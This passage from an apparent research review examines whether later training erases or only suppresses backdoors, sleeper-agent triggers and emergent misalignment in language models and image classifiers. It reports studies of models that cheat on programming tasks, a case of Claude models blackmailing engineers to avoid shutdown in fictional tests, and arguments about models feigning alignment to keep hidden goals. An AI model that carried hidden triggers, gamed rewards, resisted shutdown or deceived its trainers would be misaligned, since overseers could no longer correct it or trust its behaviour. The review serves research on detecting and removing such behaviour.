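*How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* describes a later experiment with a more hopeful result. It applied pirate training to backdoored copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, then briefly trained them on answers the backdoored model had written to ordinary requests. The second round often restored mathematical ability without bringing back much of the bad behavior. The best balance between safety and ability came after ten steps, or 320 examples, and both seemed to decline after that. The two experiments may therefore differ mainly in how long the second round lasted, though they also used different models and backdoors. Training on a backdoored model's answers is also risky, because they might pass on the misbehavior unnoticed.

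During training on ordinary answers, a backdoor's success rate sometimes fell sharply and then rose again, with no change in the data. To see how common this was, the team trained six saved copies of each 70-billion-parameter model on ordinary answers, with each copy taken from a different stage of backdoor training. The backdoor returned in several runs. The training loss sometimes jumped as it came back, and returns also occurred at lower learning rates. Returns were far rarer when the training used pirate answers.

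The team doesn't know the cause. One possibility, inferred from these facts, is that the first steps of training change how the model begins all its answers, and this change briefly outweighs the triggered response. Later steps would then fit the finer details of the data and partly undo the change. Pirate training would have to keep the change because every answer depends on it, so the backdoor should return less often there. An experimenter who stopped at the low point would have recorded the backdoor as removed.

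### Why the learning rate matters so much

With a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. With 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked. If only the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps mattered, the lower rate would have needed three times as many steps, or fewer than 96.

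*Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs* reports the same pattern for behavior that comes from instructions in the prompt. In one test, the prompt told a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise, and the flag was 0 in every training example. At a high learning rate, the model soon mentioned elephants regardless of the flag. At rates 6 to 30 times lower, models in tests like this one often kept following the instruction, even when the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps had reached 4 to 56 times the amount that made them ignore it at the high rate. The number of steps needed varied up to about fourfold between repeated runs, so chance could explain the smallest of these gaps but can't easily explain the largest.

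Random movement of the weights might account for part of the effect. If successive steps point in unrelated directions, the distance from the starting weights grows with the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. Covering the same distance at a learning rate N times lower then takes N² times as many steps. At a third of the rate, that is nine times as many, which is close to what happened in the sleeper agents. But in the most extreme Qwen tests, even 50N times as many steps were not enough, and that is more than N² because N was never above 30. Something else must have contributed there, and nobody measured how far the weights had moved.

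High learning rates also damage the model, though perhaps not deeply. In the elephant test, training on 40 hard math examples restored most of the lost ability without bringing back much of the original behavior. The researchers conclude that the high rate had suppressed the ability rather than removed it. Backdoors that stop working after such training may also be only suppressed.

### Measuring removal against lost ability

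The team's follow-up, *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms*, covers 15 backdoors in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Most used the deployment tag as the trigger, and the rest used phrases such as "Cats: True". The triggered behaviors included insults, compliments, refusals, answers in Spanish and constant references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

To separate removal from general damage, the researchers saved copies of the model during clean training and measured two numbers for each. One was c, the mathematics score as a share of the score before clean training. The other was b, the attack success rate. A developer can also mix two copies by choosing one at random for each request. Suppose one copy has c = 0.9 and b = 0.2. Using it for half the requests and the original model, with c = b = 1, for the other half gives

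c = ½(0.9 + 1) = 0.95 and b = ½(0.2 + 1) = 0.6.

The trade-off curve shows the lowest b that such mixing can reach for each value of c. Mixing the original model with a useless one, for which c and b are both zero, gives the line b = c. This is the worst case for the defender, and the area under the line is ½. If training removes a backdoor without lowering c, the area is zero.

These curves make removal look somewhat easier than it is. They show the best copies, chosen by attack success rate, which a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure, and choosing from noisy results favors lucky copies. A mathematics score can also fail to reflect damage to other abilities.

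Even by this generous measure, pirate training reduced the success rate of the most durable backdoors by only about 25% on average before the mathematics score had dropped by 10%. By comparison, using a useless model to answer a tenth of requests would reduce both the success rate and the mathematics score by 10%.

To check whether any recently learned behavior would be this easy or hard to remove, the team trained the Llama model on the answers to a general-knowledge test and then on pirate speech. The model forgot very few of the answers, so pirate training doesn't erase whatever a model learned last. But memorized answers may need only small weight changes, and the team didn't test a more complex skill.

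### How the backdoor entered the model

Backdoors inserted by full fine-tuning lasted much longer than those inserted with LoRA. Durability rose with LoRA rank and approached that of full fine-tuning at high ranks. Backdoors were especially fragile with continued LoRA, in which clean training presumably kept adjusting the same added matrices that held the backdoor.

The geometry of LoRA suggests a reason for that last result, though the follow-up doesn't test it. In a layer with weights W + sBA, an activation h reaches the matrix B only as Ah, a list of r numbers, where r is the LoRA's rank. A gradient step on B from a clean activation h_c therefore changes the layer's output for a triggered activation h_t in proportion to (Ah_c) · (Ah_t). Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√r in size, which is 0.25 for 16 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,096. Clean training should therefore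 interfere more with the backdoor when the rank is lower. This argument doesn't cover clean training with a fresh LoRA, where low-rank backdoors may already be weaker before that training starts.

The previous section's LoRA threshold concerns a different question, whether a LoRA update can outweigh a backdoor already in the original weights. Both results would follow if low-rank changes are generally weaker than full ones, whether an attacker or a defender makes them.

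How long a backdoor lasted also depended on its content. Some lasted well even when the team used LoRA, while others were fragile even after full fine-tuning. Triggers that openly asked for the behavior, such as "Please mention cats in your response", lasted longer than triggers that didn't. The model's ordinary instruction-following probably supports such backdoors, so their durability is a poor guide to how long arbitrary backdoors last.

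Password-locked behavior, in which a model responds badly to certain requests unless the prompt contains a password, was more fragile. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to give wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained the password. The more examples with the password this training included, the more easily later training without the password restored good performance. The same happened with the 15 backdoors. The team's best guess is that training with the password keeps the good behavior readily available, so later training has little to rebuild.

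The content of clean prompts can affect whether training removes a backdoor. In one experiment, the backdoor was a written instruction in the prompt, such as one to mention cats whenever a certain string appeared. When every clean training prompt included this instruction, pirate training removed the behavior without lowering the mathematics score. When the instruction appeared only during testing, the behavior mostly survived. In the first case, the model could learn to ignore the instruction because it never affected the right answer. A backdoor trained into the weights might respond differently.

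Several factors that looked important in the first replication had no consistent effect in the second. More backdoor training generally made the 70-billion-parameter sleeper agents' backdoors more durable, but it stopped helping the 15 backdoors in the smaller model past a certain point. Among Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones mostly kept two backdoors slightly better at one learning rate, but size made no difference at a higher one. The advantage of SOAP didn't clearly carry over to the other backdoors, and turning off weight decay while inserting the backdoor had no noticeable effect. Distillation, however, again made backdoors less durable.

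### What the explanations can account for

According to the weak-forgetting account, backdoors fade more when the new data more closely resembles the triggering inputs. That can't explain the advantage of pirate speech, since both sets of answers were written for the same kind of requests and neither set included the tag. The prompt-rule experiment supports the account better, because there the team changed the prompts.

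Huang and colleagues also found some support for this, since a backdoor never survived intact when they trained in a second one with the same type of trigger. But in their design, triggers of the same type also shared a phrase that the model produced when it detected them, and this phrase, rather than the similarity of the triggers, may have caused the interference. Backdoors were more resistant when two to four were planted at once. A later backdoor then erased about 36% of the originals, compared with 56% when there was only one.

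If triggered and ordinary requests shared nothing inside the model, pirate training should have failed everywhere. Its success suggests that they share at least the late steps that choose the wording of an answer. The return of the backdoor suggests that the model's recognition of the tag, and the link from the tag to the hostile phrase, stayed intact in earlier steps. This fits a partial version of the separate-features account, but the team didn't inspect the models' activations.

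The loss-basin account predicts that large steps will remove a backdoor where many small ones fail, and the learning-rate results fit this prediction. But they don't show that the weights left the backdoored region. If the weights had left it, a short round of training on normal speech should not have restored the backdoor. A high learning rate may instead establish the new behavior more strongly.

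Training on ordinary answers may have done so little because, like Anthropic's safety training, it left little error to correct. This is an inference from the gradient account, not the team's claim. If the model gives each word of an ordinary answer a probability of 0.8 and each word of a pirate answer 0.05, the errors are 0.2 and 0.95, so the pirate error is almost five times as large. Adam would cancel much of this difference in size, but not the consistent direction in which pirate answers push the model. SebastianP, a member of the team, likewise expects reinforcement learning and training on a model's own outputs to be much worse at removing backdoors, though the team hasn't tested this.

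Two facts weaken the inference. The ordinary answers came from a different model, so they contained errors, and training on them at high rates could harm other abilities. A lack of error also can't explain why one small model kept its backdoor through pirate training too.

### Conditions that favor removal

The table combines the replications with results from earlier sections. In most cases "removal" means only that the behavior stopped.

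| Condition | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Clean answers teach a new habit that applies to every request | Pirate answers did better than ordinary ones in four of five sleeper agents, and on average across the 15 backdoors | Strong for stopping the behavior, but the backdoor can return |
| High learning rate | Large effects in the sleeper agents and in several tests with instructions | Strong, at a cost in ability |
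| The attacker used a low-rank LoRA | Durability rose with rank across 15 backdoors | Strong in one 8B model |
| Extensive practice with a password that switches the bad behavior off | Similar results in a Qwen model and the 15 backdoors | Moderate |
| Clean prompts include the rule or something close to the trigger | Rules in prompts, and second backdoors with the same trigger type | Moderate, since neither test isolates likeness to a trained trigger |
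| Clean data leaves errors to correct | Unseen examples weakened a programming agent's backdoor, and forced feature changes removed backdoors from image classifiers | Moderate elsewhere, indirect for sleeper agents |
| The model has only one backdoor | Later backdoors erased single ones more often than groups | Limited to one study |
| Short backdoor training | Helped removal in 70B models but not clearly in 8B ones | Conflicting |
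| Small model | Helped in some studies, while the most durable Llama backdoor was in the smaller model | Conflicting |

Training on pirate answers teaches the model a new habit and also starts with large errors, so the replications don't show which matters more. An experimenter could separate the two by answering each request in a different unusual style, while matching the starting loss of the pirate data. If large errors are enough, the mixed styles should weaken the backdoor about as much as pirate speech. If the model has to learn a single habit that carries over to triggered requests, pirate speech should work much better. Tracking the probability of the hostile phrase during both runs would show the difference before either backdoor stopped working.

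## Recovery tests of whether the behavior was erased

A backdoor that has stopped working may still be in the weights. This happened with sleeper agent models, which lost their backdoor when they were trained to talk like pirates and regained it when they were trained to talk normally again. Researchers check for this by trying to bring a lost behavior back. If it returns after very little retraining, or after only a change of prompt, its mechanism was probably still there, since relearning it would have taken more training.

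What counts as very little depends on how fast a network learns the behavior for the first time. The test therefore needs a control: a similar network that never had the behavior. If the treated network needs N steps to show the behavior again and the control needs N₀, the share of training saved is

S = 1 − N/N₀.

If the behavior returns after N = 50 steps and the control needs N₀ = 1,000 steps to learn it, S is 0.95, so something useful must have survived. If the control needs only 60 steps, S is 0.17, and the quick return mostly shows that the behavior is easy to learn.

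If a behavior returns slowly during fine-tuning, that doesn't prove it was erased. Some unlearning methods deliberately make fine-tuning slower or harder, which would delay relearning even if the information were intact (Deeb and Roger, 2024, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*).

### Backdoors in purified image classifiers

Min, Qin and colleagues, who had proposed Feature Shift Tuning, later tested whether it and other defenses erase backdoors. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), they purified CIFAR-10 classifiers and then retrained them for five epochs on 1,000 pictures, almost all of them clean. For comparison, they gave the same retraining to a network that had never had a backdoor. They also compared the classifiers with a network that had undergone exact purification, in which a defender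 who knows the trigger trains the network on real triggered pictures with correct labels.

| Attack success rate | Before retraining (average) | BadNets, after | Blended, after | SSBA, after | Label-consistent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
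| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| Neuron pruning (ANP) | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| Reconstructed triggers (BTI) | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |
| Path-aware minimization | 2.2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 8.3% |

Feature Shift Tuning and FT-SAM use only clean data, and both had appeared to work when judged by attack success rate. The retraining results suggest that they had mostly suppressed the backdoors rather than erased them. Generally useful image features can't explain the gap, because the never-backdoored network had those too and classified 95% of clean pictures correctly.

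The gap depends on the amount of poison. Min and colleagues used five poisoned pictures for BadNets and note that ten would significantly raise the never-backdoored network's success rate too. Their claim that such a network can't learn the backdoor in this test is therefore true only for the small amounts they chose. Retraining both kinds of network with several amounts would show how large the purified networks' advantage is.

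To find out why exact purification held up, they moved in a straight line from each purified network's weights back to the backdoored network's weights. With exact purification, the attack success rate stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. With the other defenses, it passed 20% somewhere after the halfway point. Those defenses seem to move the weights only slightly beyond the point where the backdoor stops working, so a short move back restores it.

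Min and colleagues go further and conclude that purified and backdoored networks lie in separate loss basins. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they measured the error on triggered images instead of the training loss.

Path-aware minimization, the same paper's own defense, tests whether distance from the backdoored weights matters. At each step, it computes the gradient at a point partway back towards those weights, which pushes the network further from them. After retraining, the attack's average success rate was 5% with this defense and 92% with BTI. Both methods train on the same kind of reconstructed triggers, so the difference must come from how they use them.

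Path-aware minimization did less well on a wider range of attacks. Zhu and colleagues retrained networks treated with it as part of their 2026 tests of a continual-learning method, and the average attack success rate across ten attacks rose to 45%. Even direct training on real triggered pictures failed against Refool, an attack whose trigger resembles a reflection in glass. Retraining brought its success rate back up to 71%. Part of the mechanism may have survived, or a few examples may be enough to teach this trigger to any network. Retraining a never-backdoored network on the same pictures would help distinguish between these explanations.

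Results for the same defense also vary between studies. After neuron pruning, the BadNets backdoor returned to 100% in the 2024 experiments but only to 4% in those of Zhu and colleagues.

Comparing activations doesn't reliably show whether a backdoor was erased. Zhu and colleagues scored how closely each purified network's backdoor-related activations resembled those of the original backdoored network, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the WaNet attack, networks purified by their method and by an earlier one, shared adversarial unlearning, had nearly identical scores of 0.18, but retraining restored the backdoor to 13% in one and 96% in the other. Pruned BadNets networks had a high score of 0.62, although their backdoor barely returned. The researchers treat activation similarity and retraining as complementary tests of removal, but the two tests disagree in these cases.

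Changes to the input alone can also revive a backdoor. Min and colleagues found input changes that raised the attack success rate in purified networks by an average of 66 percentage points but had little effect on networks that never had a backdoor. This difference is partly due to their method. An earlier version also fooled clean networks, so they penalized input changes that worked on an exactly purified network, which stood in for a clean one.

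There is less evidence on larger models. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested defenses on a 7-billion-parameter image-and-text model. After either of two pruning defenses, as few as 50 poisoned examples brought the backdoors back to high success rates. The backdoors returned much more slowly after a defense that removes specific directions from the weights. The comparison covers only models that once had the backdoor, so it ranks the defenses but doesn't show whether the best one erased the backdoor.

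### A changed guess or a thin wrapper

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2023) explains the apparent loss of ordinary abilities after fine-tuning as a change in which task the model infers from a prompt. Suppose a model treats an ambiguous prompt as task A 90% of the time, and fine-tuning on task B reduces this to 10%. Its score on A collapses even if it can still do A perfectly, and a prompt that clearly calls for A restores the score. The paper found that changing the prompt could bring back abilities that seemed lost. This is strong evidence that the abilities survived fine-tuning, because a prompt doesn't change the weights and so can't rebuild a mechanism in them.

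*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a case that fits this view. All 12 fine-tuned versions of its models lost three percentage points on commonsense questions. The loss looked like catastrophic forgetting but disappeared under the right control, because only how the models expressed the ability in long answers had changed.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over an intact ability. They trained a small transformer to count how often the letter *a* appears in a string, then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings where *b* always appeared once more than *a*. The network could solve the new task by counting *a* and adding one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of its ability to count *a*,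 so the old counting mechanism was still there.

They also retrained the network on its original task. It recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps when the original training had often included counting *b*, and in about 3,000 when it rarely had. A control that had learned to count *b* but never *a* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The network therefore needed at least 78% fewer steps than the control when counting *b* had been common in its original training, but only about a third fewer when it had been rare.

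A test on story-writing models gave a similar but less certain result. Jain and colleagues trained models to write stories with plot twists, then fine-tuned them not to. Two of the fine-tuned models put twists in 12% of their stories, the same share as a control model never trained on twists. After 30 steps of relearning, the two fine-tuned models reached 56% and 44%, while the control reached 31%. Nearly all of these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories. The training loss supports the result, since it never fell as low for the controls as for the fine-tuned models.

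### Testing on facts that retraining can't teach

Relearning tests have a weakness even with a control, because the retraining data may itself teach the behavior. One solution is to retrain the model on some of the lost facts and test it on others that can't be inferred from them.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a recovery test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They taught a model facts about 100,000 fictional people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then took copies of the model from different points in the training on new people, retrained each copy on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and 96% for the copy from the end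 of training. The retraining couldn't have supplied those answers, so the model must have kept them.

The example from safety training is weaker evidence that the original behavior survived. Fine-tuning a chatbot on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity cut its safety score from 100% to zero, and training it on ten refusals restored the score to about 99%. Refusing is easy to teach, so this result needs a comparison with a model that never had safety training.

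Deeb and Roger used the same split to test methods for removing knowledge from an 8-billion-parameter model. After retraining on some of the facts, the model's accuracy on the others was at least 88% of the accuracy of an untreated model retrained the same way. Lucky guesses inflate this ratio. For example, if accuracy falls from 60% to 53% on questions with four options, the ratio is 88%, but the model keeps only 80% of its advantage over guessing. They also found signs that facts learned in a later fine-tuning stage are easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. A defense that erases a backdoor planted by fine-tuning may therefore fail against one planted in pretraining.

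Newer work shows that real erosion can happen alongside a loss of access. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found cases where old facts disappeared, partly returned as the model continued training on new facts alone, and then slowly faded. They explain this with a simple memory in which each fact i has a key

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1−α) eᵢ,

where μ is common to all facts and eᵢ is specific to one. The specific parts are nearly perpendicular, so the inner product of any two keys is about α. Training on new facts therefore moves the internal states of all old facts in the same direction, by an amount proportional to α.

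For example, suppose the right answer to an old question scores 7, another old answer scores 4 and the best new answer scores 3. A shift that adds 5 to every new answer's score raises the best one to 8, so the model gets the question wrong. The right answer still scores higher than the other old answer, and removing the shift puts it back on top. Smaller changes specific to each fact gradually reorder the old answers too, and these changes cause the lasting loss.

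The strongest test used a pretrained model with about a billion parameters. Removing the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. The edit involved no retraining, so it can't have taught the model the facts again. Old facts returned on their own only when the new facts were arbitrary. When the kind of product in a new fact hinted at its manufacturer, the old facts stayed hidden because the shift kept helping with the new answers.

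The sleeper-agent backdoors that disappeared and came back during training on ordinary answers followed a similar course. Nobody has tested whether a common shift caused this, but the same edit could be used to check, by applying it to the model from when the backdoor was weakest.

### Lost access or useful features?

*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (Trivedi and Melwani, 2026) makes the most sweeping claim about lost access. Trivedi and Melwani trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on ten tasks in sequence, each with ten CIFAR-100 classes. Accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero. They then froze all but the last layer and trained a new last layer on the first task's images, which raised accuracy to 41.5%, or 75.7% of the original figure. A sequel, *The Stable Recovery Manifold* (2026), reports recovery of about 70% throughout the ten tasks.

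Trivedi and Melwani conclude that forgetting is mainly a failure of access at the last layer. The last layer did fail, since the network scored exactly zero, which is worse than guessing and means it never chose the right old label. But the recovery figure doesn't show that the network remembered the first task, because the new layer was trained on that task's pictures and the experiments didn't include a comparison network that had never seen them.

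Their results for earlier layers make this problem worse. A classifier trained on the first layer's features scored 64.5% just after the first task and 66.7% after all ten. Training on other tasks can't have strengthened a memory of the first, so it must have improved features that are useful for pictures in general. Moving the weights in the direction of the first task's original training also failed to recover the task.

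Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, compared a network trained on a sequence of image tasks with a control network trained on the same sequence with one task left out. They gave each network a new last layer and measured how well it performed on the omitted task. The first network's advantage shrank almost to zero as training continued, so most of the knowledge that seemed to have survived could be learned from the other tasks.

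They also measured forgetting relative to what the network had gained from a task. If accuracy with a new last layer rises from 60% to 70% during a task and later falls to 61%, the network has lost only nine points, but 90% of the gain. By this measure, forgetting was about as severe in the internal features as in the outputs, except for the first few tasks. Pretrained networks may differ. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) reports that their features lose very little, although the task may have contributed little to those features.

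A control that never learned the behavior can reverse the conclusion of a recovery test. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had unlearned a category with controls trained from scratch without it. The unlearned generators relearned the category less readily than the controls on handwritten digits, but all of them relearned it more readily on photographs of faces.

The objection is weaker for backdoors than for ordinary image tasks. Clean data can teach a network to see edges and shapes, but not that a small checkerboard means "airplane". The never-backdoored networks in the 2024 experiments also had the general features and still didn't learn the attack. The experiments don't show which part of the backdoor survived, however. A purified network might keep only its trigger detector and quickly learn a new link from it to the attacker's label. A control network backdoored with the same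 trigger but a different target label would help to show whether the original link survived too. If the control learned the original attack as fast as the purified network did, a surviving detector would be enough to explain the result.

A version of the split-facts test would be more decisive. An experimenter could plant 100 triggers, each with its own arbitrary response, and train on clean data until they all stop working. Because the responses are arbitrary, retraining on 50 of the triggers couldn't teach the model the responses to the other 50. If the other 50 also started working again, clean training had only suppressed them.

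## Conditional behavior that nobody planted

Conditional behavior can arise by accident, when a feature of the training data correlates with a particular kind of response. Researchers chose most of the triggers described so far, and many were odd strings or patterns that ordinary data never contains, so those backdoors might survive only because their triggers are unusual. If accidental behaviors also survive later training, persistence doesn't depend on an artificial trigger.

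### Accidental cues in ordinary data

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports many such behaviors in Tülu 3, a language model whose developers released all its fine-tuning data. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with code that nobody asked for. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the fine-tuning data, and 85% of those uses come from one set of coding exercises. The model had apparently learned to treat formal language as a request for code.

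The developers trained Tülu 3 with supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Murray and colleagues measured three accidental behaviors after each stage. The later stages strengthened some and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but generally did not remove them.

Another accidental behavior survived training that should have discouraged it. In one set of Tülu 3's math training examples, many questions used LaTeX, a typesetting notation, and many answers used a Python algebra library. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it makes up the library's output, which is often wrong. Adding LaTeX to otherwise unchanged problems increased its use of the library by 50% and lowered its accuracy. The habit persisted through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct math answers. But the made-up output is sometimes right, so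 the reward may have only weakly discouraged it.

These results fit the weak-forgetting account, but Murray and colleagues didn't put a planted backdoor through the same stages, so we can't compare how long accidental and planted behaviors last.

Changing the original data was more reliable. Tülu 3 had learned from about 250 examples to reject false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. It also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained new models with fewer of these examples, or added examples that accepted true claims, the false denials became rarer.

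### Insecure code followed by harmless chats

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. Models trained to write insecure code without warning the user have praised Nazis and given dangerous medical advice.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether later training on good examples removes this misbehavior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 chats with helpful and harmless answers. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. In half of the tests, a system prompt told the model to write its answer as a Python string, a harmless instruction that resembles the insecure-code data.

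Misaligned answers became rarer as the number of chats increased, with and without the Python format. After 10,000 chats, the rate was 0.1% or less on the plain questions and 0.41% with the Python format. GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers in that format. The 0.41% is only about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), but the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 after as many as 43,000 chats, and with a different collection of chats, so it is unlikely to be chance.

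These results are better evidence that a condition can survive than that it survives at full strength. In the original study of emergent misalignment, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to plain questions and 65% of the time when the prompt evoked coding. If the rates here started near those levels, the chats reduced both by more than 99%. The gap between the two kinds of prompt already existed before the chats.

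### The same data in one training run

Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code and harmless chats in a single training run, and the condition was then much stronger.

| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed data, 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Mixed data, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chats | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |

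GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers in the Python format even more often, 43.3% of the time with 90% insecure code and 31.2% with 20%.

The results probably differ because mixed training keeps supplying both kinds of example, so the model can fit them all by learning when each behavior applies. In the two-stage version, the second stage contains no insecure-code examples to maintain the misbehavior. The comparison is rough because the total amounts of data may differ, but the order of the training data seems to matter a great deal here, contrary to the argument about the model trained to be racist only towards Italians.

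The condition can also be a topic instead of a format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% when it asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

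Developers may find such cues hard to guess. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to answer as Hitler from examples with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In later tests that used the same answer format, the model called itself Hitler almost every time that prompt appeared. It sometimes did so even when the prompt told it never to adopt an unexpected character.

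Incidental features of the good examples can also make misbehavior seem easier to remove than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost at once, but differences in response length explained most of this effect. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go back and forth between good and bad behavior.

### A model that behaved well only in chat

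In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a case closer to commercial training. They trained a model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat, and then misbehaved in unrelated tests.

They next gave the model safety training on chat-like prompts, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this eliminated misbehavior in chat-like tests, but in some tests where the model acted as an agent, misbehavior continued at up to 70% of its earlier rate. For example, a model that had misbehaved in 40% of cases would still do so in up to 28%.

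A gap between chat and agentic tests after safety training would be weak evidence without the earlier rates, because misbehavior can vary widely between tests even without safety training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reproduced the first part of the experiment with open models. Many of the models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior was inconsistent. One model with 7 billion parameters misbehaved 65% of the time in a test about framing a colleague, but only 2.5% of the time on open-ended questions.

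Safety training can make a behavior conditional by correcting it on some inputs and not others. Suppose a model's tendency to misbehave scores 10 in both chats and agentic tasks. Each training step on chats lowers the chat score by 1 and the agentic score by 0.3. When the chat score reaches zero, training has nothing left to correct, but the agentic score is still 7. The model now misbehaves only when it acts as an agent, although nobody trained it to make that distinction.

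### How far a correction spreads

Both experiments suggest that later training corrects behavior most fully on inputs similar to the ones it used. If so, a wider range of training prompts should help.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes a test of this with a different misbehavior. Some Claude models had blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic thinks this tendency came mostly from pretraining, and that safety training failed to remove it because nearly all of that training used chats without tools.

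The researchers added tool descriptions and varied system prompts to chat-style training tasks. They left the users' messages unchanged, and the tasks never required the tools. Mixing these tasks with the simple chats produced a small but significant improvement in tests that tempted the model to misbehave. Even a superficial change in the prompts therefore helped the correction spread slightly.

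Training on prompts that closely resembled the tests, with answers in which the model simply declined to misbehave, reduced its misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the answers to include reasoning about values and ethics lowered the rate to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, produced the same improvement, even though these prompts were quite unlike the tests.

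How far a correction spreads therefore depends on the content of the answers as well as the similarity between prompts. The content also mattered when researchers trained sleeper agents on pirate speech.

Good behavior can also persist through later training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that developers' safety training may not carry over to complex agentic tasks, but when the researchers trained agents directly for safety, the gains survived later training for helpfulness. Earlier work had usually found that training for helpfulness makes models less safe. The researchers suggest that safe and helpful behavior overlap more in agentic tasks, in which case training for one would also support the other.

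### Broad and narrow misalignment

If the model stored its general and conditional misbehavior as separate features, that would explain these results. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, found that broad and narrow misalignment have distinct linear representations, and that fine-tuning produces the broad kind by default. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a similar separation may explain why later training suppresses misbehavior on standard questions but leaves some that a cue can still trigger.

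"Narrow" and "conditional" misalignment are different. A narrowly misaligned model might give bad medical advice and behave well on every other subject. The models trained on insecure code misbehave on many subjects once the Python format appears, so their misbehavior is conditional but broad. They might use the same broad representation with or without the format, which would only make it more active. *An Emergent Mirage* also found only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature.

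A more direct test of the suggestion would compare the model's activations on plain and Python-format questions before and after the harmless chats. If the two kinds of misbehavior have separate representations, the chats should weaken one much more than the other. If they share a representation, the chats should weaken it for both kinds of question, and the Python format should still activate what remains.

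### Goals that training does not expose

Some researchers have extended this reasoning from behaviors to goals. Suppose a model has a goal that its developers don't want, knows that it is in training, and behaves well so that training won't change the goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) argues that such a model's goal may "crystallize", because the goal's content would no longer make much difference to the model's outputs and training would put little pressure on it. Some pressure would remain if the model still pursued its own goal to some extent during training, or misjudged when it was safe to stop behaving well.

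A short calculation separates two reasons why the pressure might vanish. Treat the goal's content as a number G, and let b be the model's behavior on the training inputs and R its reward. By the chain rule,

dR/dG = (dR/db) × (db/dG).

The first factor is zero if the behavior already earns the highest possible reward, because there is no error to correct. The second is zero if a small change in the goal would not change the behavior. If either factor is zero, the gradient on G is zero.

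But a zero gradient doesn't stop the goal from changing. Joe Carlsmith, in *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, credits this objection to Katja Grace. A model with the goal of making paperclips later and one with the goal of making staples later both have reason to behave well now. They earn the same reward, so noise or regularization could turn one goal into the other. Weight decay alone would probably do this very slowly.

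A commenter on a Redwood Research post suggested that the drift might not be random, because training could favor the simplest goal that still makes the model pretend to be aligned. A simpler goal would leave more capacity for the task.

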